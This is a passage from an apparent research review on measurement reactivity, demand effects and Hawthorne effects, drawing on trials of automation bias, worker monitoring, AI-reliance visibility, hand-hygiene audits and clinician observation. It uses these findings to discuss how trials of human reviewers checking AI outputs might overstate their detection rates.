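The average effect, 0.06 standard deviations, is small. If reviewers' individual detection rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the effect would be 0.6 points. It is the same for objective and self-reported outcomes, which suggests that people did not merely give more positive answers.

Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is real but small and inconsistent. The six preregistered trials, which contain over half of all the participants, give reason for more doubt because they found no average effect. The pooled data also show signs of publication bias. Still, results varied considerably across those six trials (I² of 72%), so some questionnaires may have an effect even though the average is near zero. The review also left out trials of objective measurement, such as pedometers, so its averages can't be used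 to estimate the effect of screen recording.

### The Solomon four-group design

When a trial tests every participant at the start, researchers can't tell how the test itself affected the results. The Solomon four-group design solves this by randomising participants twice, once to the treatment or control condition and once to a baseline test or no test. Researchers measure everyone at the end. The table gives invented detection rates for a trial of a review tool that either shows or hides the AI's sources.

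| | Sources shown | Sources hidden | Effect of showing sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline test | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| No baseline test | 82% | 70% | 12 points |
| Effect of the test | 6 points | 10 points | −4 points |

An ordinary trial with a baseline test would produce only the first row. It would show that reviewers who see sources catch 88% of failures, although the figure is 82% for those who see sources without having taken the test. It would also understate the benefit of showing sources, because the test had already made the reviewers without sources more careful. The −4 in the corner is the interaction. If it were zero, the additivity assumption would hold for the baseline test.

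The main drawback is that the design needs a large sample. The interaction compares four averages, each from a quarter of the participants, so its standard error is twice that of a comparison between two halves of the same sample. Detecting an interaction as large as a given treatment effect therefore takes about four times as many people. The design also isolates only the effect of the baseline test. All four groups know they are in a study, so even the 82% is not an estimate for the deployed condition.

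### Guidance on measurement

The British project MERIT (Measurement Reactions in Trials) turned this kind of evidence into advice. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, describe six ways in which measurement can bias a health trial. McCambridge and colleagues had already described two of them: measurement can make people more receptive to the treatment, or change their behaviour so much that the treatment adds little. The other four are:

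- Researchers measure one arm more than the other.
- The measurement gives the control group part of the treatment, as when a trial of exercise advice hands everyone a pedometer.
- It leads staff to treat one group differently.
- It burdens one group so heavily that more of its members drop out.

The project's 14 recommendations reserve the Solomon design for trials with several warning signs, such as participants who know which outcome matters, an outcome with a clear social norm, repeated measurement, short follow-up and immediate feedback of results. Many oversight trials would have most of these signs.

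Other recommendations require fewer resources. Researchers can measure all arms identically, use records that the work already produces, and ask only a subset of participants about attitudes or methods. They can also plan for reactions that fade. Being measured particularly affects the first one or two readings of step counts or blood pressure, so some researchers leave them out of the analysis.

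Hiding the readings from participants also helps keep measurement from changing their behaviour. Pedometers raise physical activity when wearers can see the count, but sealed pedometers that researchers described as "posture monitors" did not. An oversight trial could likewise record what reviewers catch without showing them their scores. Disguising the purpose of a recording is a larger step, and French and colleagues insist that researchers justify it to an ethics committee and withhold as little information as possible for as short a time as possible.

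They think bias from measurement is often small enough to ignore, but they mean bias in the difference between arms. Measuring both arms in the same way can still inflate the detection rate in each.

### Bounding demand effects

Researchers who worry about demand effects usually try to hide the study's aim, but they can rarely be sure they have succeeded. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) instead tell participants how they are expected to behave.

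Their method starts from the "natural action" *a*, which is what a participant would do without any wish to please the researcher. An ordinary experiment does not observe *a*, because participants guess at the aim and adjust their behaviour by an unknown amount in an unknown direction. So the researchers tell one random group that they expect people to do more than usual, which gives an average of *a*<sup>+</sup>, and tell another group that they expect less, which gives *a*<sup>−</sup>. The natural action then lies between the two:

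*a*<sup>−</sup> ≤ *a* ≤ *a*<sup>+</sup>

This assumes that participants on average go along with the stated wish, and that the statement is a stronger cue than any hint the study already gives. The lower bound on a treatment's effect is *a*<sup>−</sup> with the treatment minus *a*<sup>+</sup> without it, and the upper bound is *a*<sup>+</sup> with the treatment minus *a*<sup>−</sup> without it.

de Quidt and colleagues tried this in seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and eleven standard tasks. The weak signal was a statement that the researchers expected people who saw the instructions to, for example, work harder than they normally would. The strong signal began "You will do us a favor if you". The table shows the gap between the groups who received opposite signals, in standard deviations.

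| Task | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing keys for a fixed fee | −0.06 | 0.78 |
| Pressing keys with a bonus for output | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Investing in a risky project | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Sharing a dollar with a stranger | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Returning money to a trusting partner | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average of all eleven tasks | 0.13 | about 0.6 |

In the key-pressing task, the one most like work, participants alternated between two keys for ten minutes and earned a point for each pair. Those on a fixed fee scored about 1,620 when the researchers asked them as a favour to work harder, and about 1,020 when asked to work less hard. A bonus of one cent per 100 points narrowed this gap to about 170 points. The bonus raised scores by 541 points in the ordinary comparison, with bounds of 530 to 588 under weak signals and 177 to 949 under strong ones. Demand effects could therefore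 change the estimate a good deal in the worst case, but they could not account for all of it.

In a similar study, Mummolo and Peterson also found that telling survey participants the researchers' hypotheses had little effect on their answers. Later studies, including *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment on automated nuclear weapons, have used that finding to defend their designs.

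De Quidt and colleagues think the weak bounds are sufficient for most experiments, but nobody can check this directly because the natural action is unobservable. They check it indirectly using five earlier money-sharing studies that varied either the participants' anonymity or the presence of a white foreigner. These changes moved giving by about 21% on average. The opposite weak signals moved giving by 17%, and the strong ones by 42%. On this evidence, the weak bounds are about the right size for ordinary experiments but leave little margin.

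### Stated expectations in an oversight trial

In an oversight trial, reviewers would all check the same AI outputs, some with known errors. One group would read that the researchers expect people who see these instructions to check more carefully than they normally would. A second group would read that the researchers expect less careful checking, and a third would read neither statement. The detection rates below are invented.

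| Statement to reviewers | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| More careful checking expected | 91% | 80% |
| No statement | 88% | 78% |
| Less careful checking expected | 83% | 74% |

If the assumptions hold, reviewers with no wish to please the researchers would catch between 83% and 91% of failures with tool A. A cautious safety case would use 83%, or 170 misses per 1,000 failures, rather than the 120 implied by the group without a statement. Tool A's advantage over tool B is between 3 percentage points (83 − 80) and 17 (91 − 74). Sampling error would widen both ranges.

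The assumption about the strength of the signal is the most likely to fail. Consent forms for oversight trials often explain that the study is about catching AI errors, and reviewers who have read this may not believe a mild statement that the researchers expect them to take less care. The lower bound would then be too high. A strong signal would be safer but would give a wider range.

Reviewers who read that the researchers expect careful checking may also infer that the AI makes many mistakes, which would make extra checking sensible. The experiment in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) has the same ambiguity. It told some users which of their actions a music recommender learns from, and those users could change their behaviour because the information is useful or because it hints at what the researchers hope to see. Giving every group of reviewers the same figure for the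 AI's error rate would reduce the problem. Researchers should also count false alarms, since some reviewers will respond to a request for care by rejecting more of the AI's output, whether it is right or wrong.

Some participants will have aims of their own that could bias their answers. *Can Digital Aid Deliver During Humanitarian Crises?* (2023) reports a trial in Afghanistan that included a check modelled on de Quidt's method, partly because recipients might exaggerate their hardship to attract more aid. A reviewer who fears that the AI will replace colleagues has a similar reason to find fault with it.

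Nobody should ask for less careful checking of live prescriptions or production code, so the second group would have to work on copies of past cases. The method removes only the wish to please the experimenter. Reviewers in all three groups know that someone is recording them, so the range of 83% to 91% still describes how reviewers work when observed. The method can also correct too much. De Quidt and colleagues note that the experimenter sometimes stands in for a real authority whose wishes also matter outside the study. If managers in deployment will press just as hard for careful checking, the estimate should include the effect of that pressure.

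### What people report about their own AI use

Researchers often ask trial participants how much they used an AI system or how often they checked it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, tested whether people answer such questions candidly. Existing surveys of AI use in the same setting disagreed by up to 40 percentage points. Ling and colleagues asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers', reasoning that people are franker about others. The students reported use about 30 points higher for their peers than for themselves.

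Kale attributes the gap to shame, since students do not want their peers to think them dishonest or unable to do the work. This image concern may not account for all 30 points, because students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, points out. The study is weaker evidence than the trials above because it did not randomise anything, and it concerns what people report, not what they do.

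The bias may reverse at work. An interviewer in Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that employees might over-report their AI use, since most employers now want staff to use it, and Imas agreed that the context matters. Researchers who rely on self-reports to sort reviewers into heavy and light users could therefore misclassify them in either direction, a problem that software logs avoid.

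### Transfer to the checking of AI

Most outcomes in these trials are health behaviours or choices in online tasks that take a few minutes. Overseers, by contrast, check an AI system's work for hours, look for failures that may be rare, and answer to an employer for the result. Subtracting 0.06 or 0.13 standard deviations from a detection rate because of these trials would therefore be a mistake.

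These averages may be too high or too low for oversight. The response to a researcher's wishes may fade in a long trial, because a month of extra effort is more tiring than ten minutes of it. On the other hand, key-pressers on a fixed fee responded to strong signals more than three times as much as those offered the bonus. Salaried reviewers are closer to the fixed-fee group in this respect, since few employers pay reviewers for each error they catch.

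The trials are more useful as a guide to design. If a trial includes a baseline test, only a random part of the sample should take it, and questions about checking habits should wait until the last case is finished. Telling participants what the researchers expect need not require many more people. In one of de Quidt's experiments, about 1,000 participants did a task once without any signal of what the researchers wanted and again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and 5% moved in the opposite direction. The resulting bounds were close to those from separate groups. An oversight trial could similarly add a strong signal before a final batch of cases.

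Zwane's design comes closest to measuring the whole effect of being studied. A company that already logs its reviewers' decisions could randomly choose which of them to survey or enrol, then compare the two groups using its ordinary logs. The reviewers left out would provide a detection rate for people no researcher has approached, which the other designs here lack.

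## Experiments that vary whether supervision of a machine is watched

Few participants in the trials described so far were checking a machine's work. Other experimenters have given people an automated aid that sometimes fails and varied whether anyone would judge how they used it. Their results are more relevant to oversight, although most participants were students or freelancers doing simple tasks.

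### Accountability and automation bias

This research began in aviation, where psychologists working with NASA in the 1990s distinguished two kinds of mistake people make with automated aids. A person makes an *omission error* by missing a problem because the aid did not report it, and a *commission error* by following the aid's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A reviewer who approves a wrong AI output without checking it makes a commission error.

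In *Automation*, Skitka measured how common both errors are. Eighty students did a simplified version of a pilot's job, tracking a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid did not announce 6 of the 100 events, and the students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that those instruments were always right, but they followed the aid 3.92 times out of six on average.

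Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people do better when they have to answer for their work. Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias. This supports the usual assumption that people supervise a machine better when someone is judging them, at least when the judge cares about errors.

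Professionals responded less to being made accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues gave pilots of computerised aircraft simulated flights with opportunities for both kinds of error. Making some pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this comparison was not randomised, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more. The experiment may have found no effect because airline pilots already answer for their mistakes, so an experimenter can add little accountability. The same could be true of AI reviewers who sign their approvals.

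The effect may also depend on how reliable the aid is. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a visual search in a combat simulation with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Accountability removed the extra errors that students otherwise made with the worse aid. If AI reviewers respond the same way, a trial will understate the advantage of a good tool over a poor one.

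Accountability can change more than how much people check a machine's work. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people work with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. That half shared more resources. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, point out that accountability often increases effort and improves decisions, but can make decisions worse when people try to anticipate what their audience prefers. A manager who expects auditors to trust an algorithm has a reason to follow it whether or not it is right.

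### Electronic monitoring and average performance

Many employers monitor staff with software that records keystrokes, calls, locations or completed tasks. If being watched generally improved work, the many studies of this practice should show it. In a 2020 workshop paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, Ravid, White and colleagues combined 73 samples covering 17,512 people. The table gives the correlation between being monitored and performance on the main task, grouped by why workers thought they were monitored.

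| Purpose of monitoring | Samples | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All purposes | 26 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.19 |
| Appraisal, loss prevention or profit | 11 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.17 |
| Administration or safety | 10 | 0.20 | 0.03 to 0.36 |
| No stated purpose | 8 | −0.05 | −0.17 to 0.07 |

With monitored and unmonitored groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.11 means their averages differ by about 0.22 standard deviations. If reviewers' detection rates had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the difference would be about two points. Ravid and colleagues also estimate that the middle 80% of true correlations across settings lie between −0.12 and 0.26, so monitoring probably lowers performance in some workplaces. On a broader measure of performance, which also counts things like learning and helping colleagues, the average correlation was only 0.05, with an interval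 that includes zero.

Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, found an even weaker link with performance, estimating a correlation of −0.01 across 70 samples. Both reviews found that monitored people reported more stress. Siegel and colleagues add that laboratory studies, such as one in which undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, probably understate the effects of monitoring in real jobs.

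Watching people who review AI output could change how they work without changing these averages much. For example, workers may only shift effort towards what the system records, which would hardly affect a broad measure of performance. In *The Invisible Eye?*, call-centre employees who were assessed at shorter intervals did better on measures of call quality. Siegel and colleagues cite a study in which airline captains cut their fuel use most when they had a target for it.

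Overall accuracy can also hide the effect of being watched when few outputs are wrong. Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 AI outputs, 50 of which are wrong. They catch 35 of the wrong outputs when unwatched and 40 when watched. The detection rate rises from 70% to 80%, but the share of all outputs they handle correctly rises only from 98.5% to 99%. If the watched reviewers also reject five good outputs, that share stays at 98.5%. A monitoring study that recorded only overall accuracy would find no effect, even though the watched reviewers missed a third fewer wrong outputs.

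In Skitka's real data, too, students with the aid performed better on average but were worse at checking than students without it. They responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid, but missed far more of the events that the aid failed to report.

### Making reliance on AI visible

The best evidence on modern AI comes from a field experiment in which the workers did not know they were in a study. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers in July 2025 through Upwork, an online labour market, for what looked like an ordinary half-hour job. One later withdrew their data. The workers sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each answer they saw an AI's answer, and if it differed they could keep their own or switch. Almog told them the AI was right 85% of the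 time.

The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would receive an offer to repeat it for $20. A human resources specialist would score the workers to guide those offers, with instructions to consider only who was likely to be most accurate in the same task with the same AI. Almog randomly varied what the specialist would see, and told the workers:

- In the private condition (150 workers), the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy.
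- In the public condition (150), the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
- In the third condition (149), the specialist saw both figures, and Almog told workers that the specialist had been assured of their strong record on the platform.

Workers switched on 30.5% of images in the private condition and 26.2% when their reliance was visible. On images where they disagreed with the AI, switching fell from 64.0% to 56.0%. Final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The public figures pool two conditions that gave nearly identical results, so the reassurance did not help. Some workers said it had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

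Watched workers switched less, and they did not make up for it with better first answers or better detection of the AI's errors. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, a 10% increase that was only weakly significant, but those answers were no more accurate. Their accuracy when they switched did not improve either, and when they kept their own answer it fell. Almog then overrode a random 14% of the switches in the private group's data. The simulated gain from working with the AI dropped from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the watched workers gained, so watched workers did about as well as if they had rejected some of the AI's answers at random.

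All the workers knew that someone would judge their accuracy, so the experiment measures the effect of also making their reliance visible, but not the effect of judging accuracy by itself.

### Why the workers held back

Almog models the choice as a threshold. Let *p* be a worker's confidence in the first answer and *κ* the AI's accuracy. A worker who is judged only on accuracy should switch whenever *p* ≤ *κ*. A worker who expects to lose marks for relying on the AI should switch only when

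*p* ≤ *κ* − *λ*

where *λ* is the expected penalty for one more switch, measured in correct answers. Between the two thresholds, the worker keeps an answer that is less likely to be right.

An exercise in the second job suggests how large this penalty might be. Almog asked 93 returning workers to rate profiles of other workers, and paid them more if the person they were matched with did well. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and an extra point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. Three switches therefore lowered a score slightly more than one wrong answer did. If workers expected the specialist to use the same weights, the model's threshold for keeping an answer would fall from 0.85 to 0.49, and someone 60% sure of an answer would keep it even if an AI that is right 85% of the time disagreed. This is a rough illustration, because an AI is usually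 less accurate than its average when a competent person disagrees with it.

The workers seem to have worried mainly about looking unsure of themselves. Almog let them choose whether the employer's public feedback would praise their effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 11.9% chose confidence, compared with 25.8% of those told that the feedback would also show whether they used the AI more than average. The second group's instructions also included a reminder that heavy reliance might concern employers, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

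### Reliance reviewed on a video call

Workers in the field experiment could gain or lose money depending on how others saw them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025) removed that motive in a companion experiment. The 220 participants, recruited through Prolific, did the same task and could earn a $5 bonus for accuracy. All then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won it. Half knew in advance that the researcher would also review how their use of the AI compared with other people's, though this review would not affect their earnings.

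| | Upwork: private | Upwork: visible | Prolific: no review | Prolific: review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% | 44.0% | 39.5% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% | 78.7% | 71.8% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% | 46.8% | 47.3% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% | 80.9% | 78.2% |

The effects were very similar. Participants who expected the review accepted lower accuracy and a smaller chance of the bonus to avoid looking dependent on the AI in front of a stranger. They were also more likely to say that the call made them uncomfortable (42 people compared with 27). Some may have guessed that the researcher disapproved of AI use, which would be a demand effect. Almog replies that, as long as the wording is neutral, responses to an authority figure's judgement are what the experiment was meant to study.

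The effect in the companion experiment came almost entirely from participants who were not white, but the larger field experiment found no such difference between ethnic groups.

The task limits what either experiment can show about oversight. Almog deliberately chose one in which effort helps little. In the companion experiment, people who spent ten seconds longer on a first answer were slightly less likely to get it right. Extra time can often help a reviewer who checks a citation or tests code make the correct decision, so visible reliance might do less harm in that kind of work, or even some good.

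### How lower reliance can pass for better oversight

Almog measured accuracy, but many oversight trials will measure how often people reject wrong AI outputs. On that measure, the watched workers could have looked better than the others. The table shows the calculation for 1,000 images. The number of switches and the final accuracy are Almog's results, but the split between right and wrong AI answers is an assumption. The private group's gain from switching does imply that at least 78% of the AI answers they adopted were right.

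| Per 1,000 images | Reliance private | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers adopted | 305 | 262 |
| Right ones (80%, assumed) | 244 | 210 |
| Wrong ones (20%, assumed) | 61 | 52 |
| Share of the AI's 150 errors not adopted | 59% | 65% |
| Final answers correct | 791 | 764 |

Watched workers reject six percentage points more of the AI's errors, yet they finish with 27 fewer correct answers. For each extra wrong answer they turn down, they turn down about four right ones. (The table counts every wrong answer that a worker did not adopt as a catch. This is generous, since workers sometimes made the same mistake unaided.)

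The 65% detection rate would be accurate for the observed condition, but it depends on people's reluctance to be seen agreeing with the AI. If nobody tracks agreement after deployment, the rate should fall back towards 59%. A developer who relied on the trial for a safety case would then expect 52 accepted errors per 1,000 images when the number would be closer to 61. Counting false alarms would reveal the problem, because observed reviewers would also reject more correct outputs.

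### Judges before elections

Scrutiny can also push people towards a machine's advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied American judges who receive advice from a risk-prediction algorithm when deciding whether to keep defendants in jail before trial. Just before competitive partisan elections, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed.

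That last result is surprising. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang) found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so one might expect following it more closely to help. The judges apparently responded to the election without making better decisions overall.

When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, voters can see the mistake, but a needless detention is much harder to notice. Almog cites evidence from Albright, another economist who has studied bail, that algorithmic recommendations can protect judges' reputations when a decision goes visibly wrong. Overseers of other AI systems could rely on recommendations for the same protection, particularly if their employer blames people more for overruling the system than for agreeing with it.

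The study cannot show that being watched caused the change. As Almog notes, public attention to a judge peaks when the judge's job is at risk, so visibility and incentives rise together. A judge who expected to lose the election over one bad release might act the same way even if no one were watching day to day.

### What people think is being judged

These results suggest the hypothesis that people who are watched shift towards whatever they think the watcher rewards. People checked the automation more when Skitka and colleagues made them answer for accuracy. Almog's workers relied less on the AI when they thought that reliance would count against them, even where this made them less accurate. The judges guarded against the mistake that voters were most likely to punish.

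On this view, a vague warning with no consequences should do little. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would scan the result. Nothing depended on the scan, and the writers weren't told what the tool looked for. Both groups mostly pasted in the chatbot's text. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the warned writers averaged 0.953 and the others 0.978. The study is too small to rule out a sizeable effect, and Tabach alternated people between groups instead of randomising them. Judges who compared pairs of texts picked the warned writer's as human 54% of the time, but all 1,999 comparisons drew on the same 21 writers, so a few writers with a natural style could account for that result.

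The hypothesis is still weakly supported, because the experiments differ in more than what people thought was being judged. They also used different tasks and incentives, and their participants ranged from students to elected judges. A direct test would have reviewers in the same job check the same AI outputs, some of them wrong. It would randomly assign each reviewer to be told that their manager will see their errors, how often they agree with the AI, both, or neither.

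| What the manager sees | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Baseline | Baseline |
| Errors only | More | About the same |
| Agreement only | More | More |
| Both | More | Somewhat more |

These are the hypothesis's predictions for a workplace where relying on AI looks bad. Almog's field experiment covers only the second and fourth rows. In a firm that wants staff to use AI, making agreement visible should instead lead reviewers to reject fewer outputs of both kinds. Almog mentions a study of child protection workers whose managers encouraged them to consult an algorithm and trained them in what information it did and did not have access to. Those workers made better use of the algorithm, and Almog suggests that the managers' support may have removed some of the stigma.

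Researchers running an oversight trial need to know what reviewers think their observers are looking at, and whether the same things will be visible in deployment. A dashboard that shows managers each reviewer's approval rate could change the detection rate even if the trial and the deployed system record the same errors.

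## Professionals measured with and without an observer

Some researchers have measured professionals at their own jobs, with and without an observer, rather than recruiting students or freelancers. Dividing one result by the other gives a ratio. This ratio could be used to estimate from any observed result what it would be without an observer, but most of these ratios come from hospitals, and the best-measured behaviour is hand hygiene.

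### Dispensers and auditors

World Health Organization guidelines list five moments at which hospital staff should clean their hands, such as before touching a patient. An auditor on the ward counts these moments and reports compliance, the share at which staff clean their hands. Electronic dispensers record every press of the lever whether or not an auditor is present, so researchers can compare counts from the same kind of dispenser with and without an auditor in view.

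In 2014, Srigley and colleagues compared staff hand hygiene at a Canadian hospital with and without a visible auditor. They used 12 audits by auditors in white coats, and staff did not know what the researchers were testing. Medical Xpress reported the result in *Health-care worker hand hygiene rates increase three-fold when auditors visible* (2014). *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) quotes hand hygiene rates of 3.75 uses an hour with an auditor and 1.48 without, a ratio of 2.5.

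That study covered hallways, while *Quantifying the Hawthorne Effect in Hand Hygiene Compliance Through Comparing Direct Observation* (Hagel, Reischke and colleagues, 2015) covered four-bed rooms in a German intensive care unit. A student sat in a room for two hours at a time and told the nurses on duty that she was observing hand hygiene. Her counts agreed well with those recorded by the dispensers. The table compares her 48 sessions with the rest of the same shifts.

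| | With observer | Rest of shift |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 96 | 288 |
| Dispenser uses | 2,029 | 2,151 |
| Uses per room per hour | 21.1 | 7.5 |
| Uses per patient per hour | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| Opportunities per patient per hour | 10.8 | 10.8 (assumed) |
| Compliance | 51% | 18% |

An audit reporting 51% would overstate ordinary compliance by 33 percentage points, or a factor of 2.8. (Hagel and colleagues round the counts before dividing, which gives 45% and just under 20%.) The weak point is the assumption that opportunities for hand cleaning were as frequent when the student was out of the room. She could count them only while she was there, and staff may have had fewer at other times. Hagel and colleagues cite another study that counted about 8 opportunities per patient per hour in the afternoon. At that rate, ordinary compliance would be 24% and the ratio 2.1.

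Staff also knew that the dispensers logged their use. The 18% figure therefore applies to work under routine logging, which is what a hospital would want to know about, since the logging continues after the auditor leaves.

### Why the ratios differ

Hagel and colleagues warn against dividing other hospitals' audit results by three, citing studies by Cheng, Eckmanns and Kohli that found very different gaps between observed and unobserved results. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* covers an intensive care unit in São Paulo, and *Hand hygiene behavior change* covers a general ward in New York. The most recent study, *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* (Rahe, Exner and Kruse, 2026), again covers German intensive care.

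| Study | Compliance without observer | With observer | Ratio | Misses per 100, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagel | 18% | 51% | 2.8 | 82 and 49 |
| Cheng | 32% | 89% | 2.8 | 68 and 11 |
| São Paulo | 40% | 71% | 1.8 | 60 and 29 |
| Eckmanns | 29% | 45% | 1.6 | 71 and 55 |
| Rahe | 53% | 70% | 1.3 | 47 and 30 |
| Kohli, units with high compliance | 79% | 98% | 1.2 | 21 and 2 |
| Kohli, units with low compliance | 40% | 47% | 1.2 | 60 and 53 |
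| New York | 91% | 97% | 1.1 | 9 and 3 |

Kohli's two groups of units have the same ratio, yet observation removed nine-tenths of the misses in one and about a tenth in the other. In New York, staff missed three times as many opportunities without an observer, even though the gap in compliance looks harmless. This comparison is rough because the measurements come from different periods and the automated system also reminded staff to clean their hands. Rahe's compliance estimate of 53% is also uncertain. It is based on staff using the dispensers 24% less without an observer, but the study's average counts, 3.9 and 2.6 uses per patient per hour, imply a drop of a third and compliance of about 47%.

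In *The Hawthorne effect on adherence to hand hygiene in patient care*, Purssell, Drey and colleagues (2020) reported Hawthorne effects ranging from −6.9% to 65.3%, a range Berkhout and colleagues later cited. Only nine studies met their criteria, which included measuring adherence with and without an observer at the same time, and none fully explained how its researchers had validated the comparison. The effect was 4.2% in one intensive care study and 16.4% on transplant wards, and it differed between medical and surgical wards of the same hospital. Purssell and colleagues suggest that staff in high-risk units may already be more careful.

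In *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, an expert group expects larger observation effects where opportunities are frequent, baseline compliance is low and complying is easy. Kohli's results contradict the point about baselines, at least in that hospital. The observer's identity may also matter. Rahe's student recorded 70% compliance, while a well-known hygiene specialist had recorded 80–85% in the same unit over the years. The effect can also vary by room. Hartmann's *DISINFACTS* (2025), a manufacturer's newsletter, describes a German study in which observed staff cleaned their hands more in patient rooms but less in waste disposal rooms, though there were few observations in the latter.

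American infection-control guidance, *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advises hospitals not to use open observation to determine routine compliance. It still recommends observers for checking technique and correcting mistakes on the spot.

### Consultations in Tanzania

A medical consultation is more like reviewing AI output than hand washing is, because a clinician has to decide what to ask and examine. In *Outpatient process quality evaluation and the Hawthorne Effect*, Leonard and Masatu (2006) studied consultations in the Arusha region of Tanzania. They interviewed patients leaving the clinic about what the clinician had asked and examined, and compared the answers with a checklist. Because patients supplied the data, the researchers could measure quality before any observer entered the room.

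The quality of clinicians' care was steady until the research team arrived, then rose by 13 percentage points. It fell again while the observer was still there, returning to about its earlier level between the 10th and 15th consultation. The quality of care from unobserved clinicians at the same facilities did not change, so a different mix of patients or the presence of researchers in the building is unlikely to have caused the rise.

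In Leonard and Masatu (2008), in *Using the Hawthorne Effect to Examine the Gap*, the same researchers turn this reaction into a measuring instrument. They write the quality of care, *q*, as

*q* = *λ*(*s*) × *θ*

where *θ* is the best care the clinician can provide and *λ* is the fraction of it that the clinician actually provides. This fraction depends on *s*, the scrutiny the clinician is under. The arrival of another doctor raises *λ* but not *θ*, since nobody learns medicine in the time it takes an observer to sit down. Leonard and Masatu also assume that each further increase in scrutiny adds less. Clinicians whose employers already supervise them closely should therefore react less, and the data fit this: public-sector clinicians reacted strongly, and most others hardly at all. But few doctors in some organisations saw enough patients for a reliable comparison.

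Most clinicians ordered more laboratory tests when the observer arrived, but those in one organisation, where management had asked them to order more tests than patients' symptoms called for, ordered fewer. The observer, a doctor, apparently brought both groups closer to what they regarded as good practice. People reviewing AI output under pressure to approve it quickly could likewise slow down when observed by someone from their own profession, then return to quick approvals once the observer no longer affected them.

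### Family doctors in Ohio

Goodwin, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Direct Observation Research with Physicians and Patients*, found much less change under observation. Research nurses watched 4,454 visits to 138 family physicians in Ohio, on two days about four months apart. For 242 patients, the researchers compared the medical record of the observed visit with that of the patient's previous visit. None of the eight characteristics they compared, including drugs prescribed, referrals and the thoroughness of the examination, differed significantly.

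Visits were 10% longer on the first day of observation than on the second, by about one minute on average. Physicians spent about half of that extra time taking the patient's history. They also spent slightly longer on examinations, planning treatment and structuring the visit. Goodwin and colleagues think this may show physicians trying to be thorough and then getting used to the nurse observing them. The study had no unobserved visits for comparison, so visits on the second day could also have been longer than usual.

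55% of physicians said the nurse had not affected them at all, and most of the others reported a slight effect. The nurses believed they had affected 17% of physicians. These answers are weak evidence, because a physician who takes an extra minute over a visit may not notice.

The difference from the Tanzanian result is probably partly due to study design. Goodwin and colleagues tried to minimise the observer's effect by telling nobody their hypotheses, observing consecutive visits and placing the observer in the least obtrusive corner. They chose nurses as observers because patients and doctors are used to having them in the room. Leonard and Masatu used a fellow doctor and think the shared profession was crucial to the reaction. The measures also differ, and records written by the physician may miss changes that patients would report.

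### Colonoscopy under observation

Colonoscopy resembles the search for AI errors in that a colonoscopist who overlooks something usually gets no sign of the miss. The usual measure of a colonoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the colonoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

*Measuring the Observer (Hawthorne) Effect on Adenoma Detection Rates* (Taghiakbari, Coman et al., 2023) compared two groups of colonoscopy patients at a Montreal hospital: 327 whose procedures a research assistant documented and filmed, and 360 whose procedures nobody observed. The adenoma detection rate was 39.4% with the observer and 28.3% without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the odds ratio was 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.17), which would raise a rate of 28.3% to about 37%.

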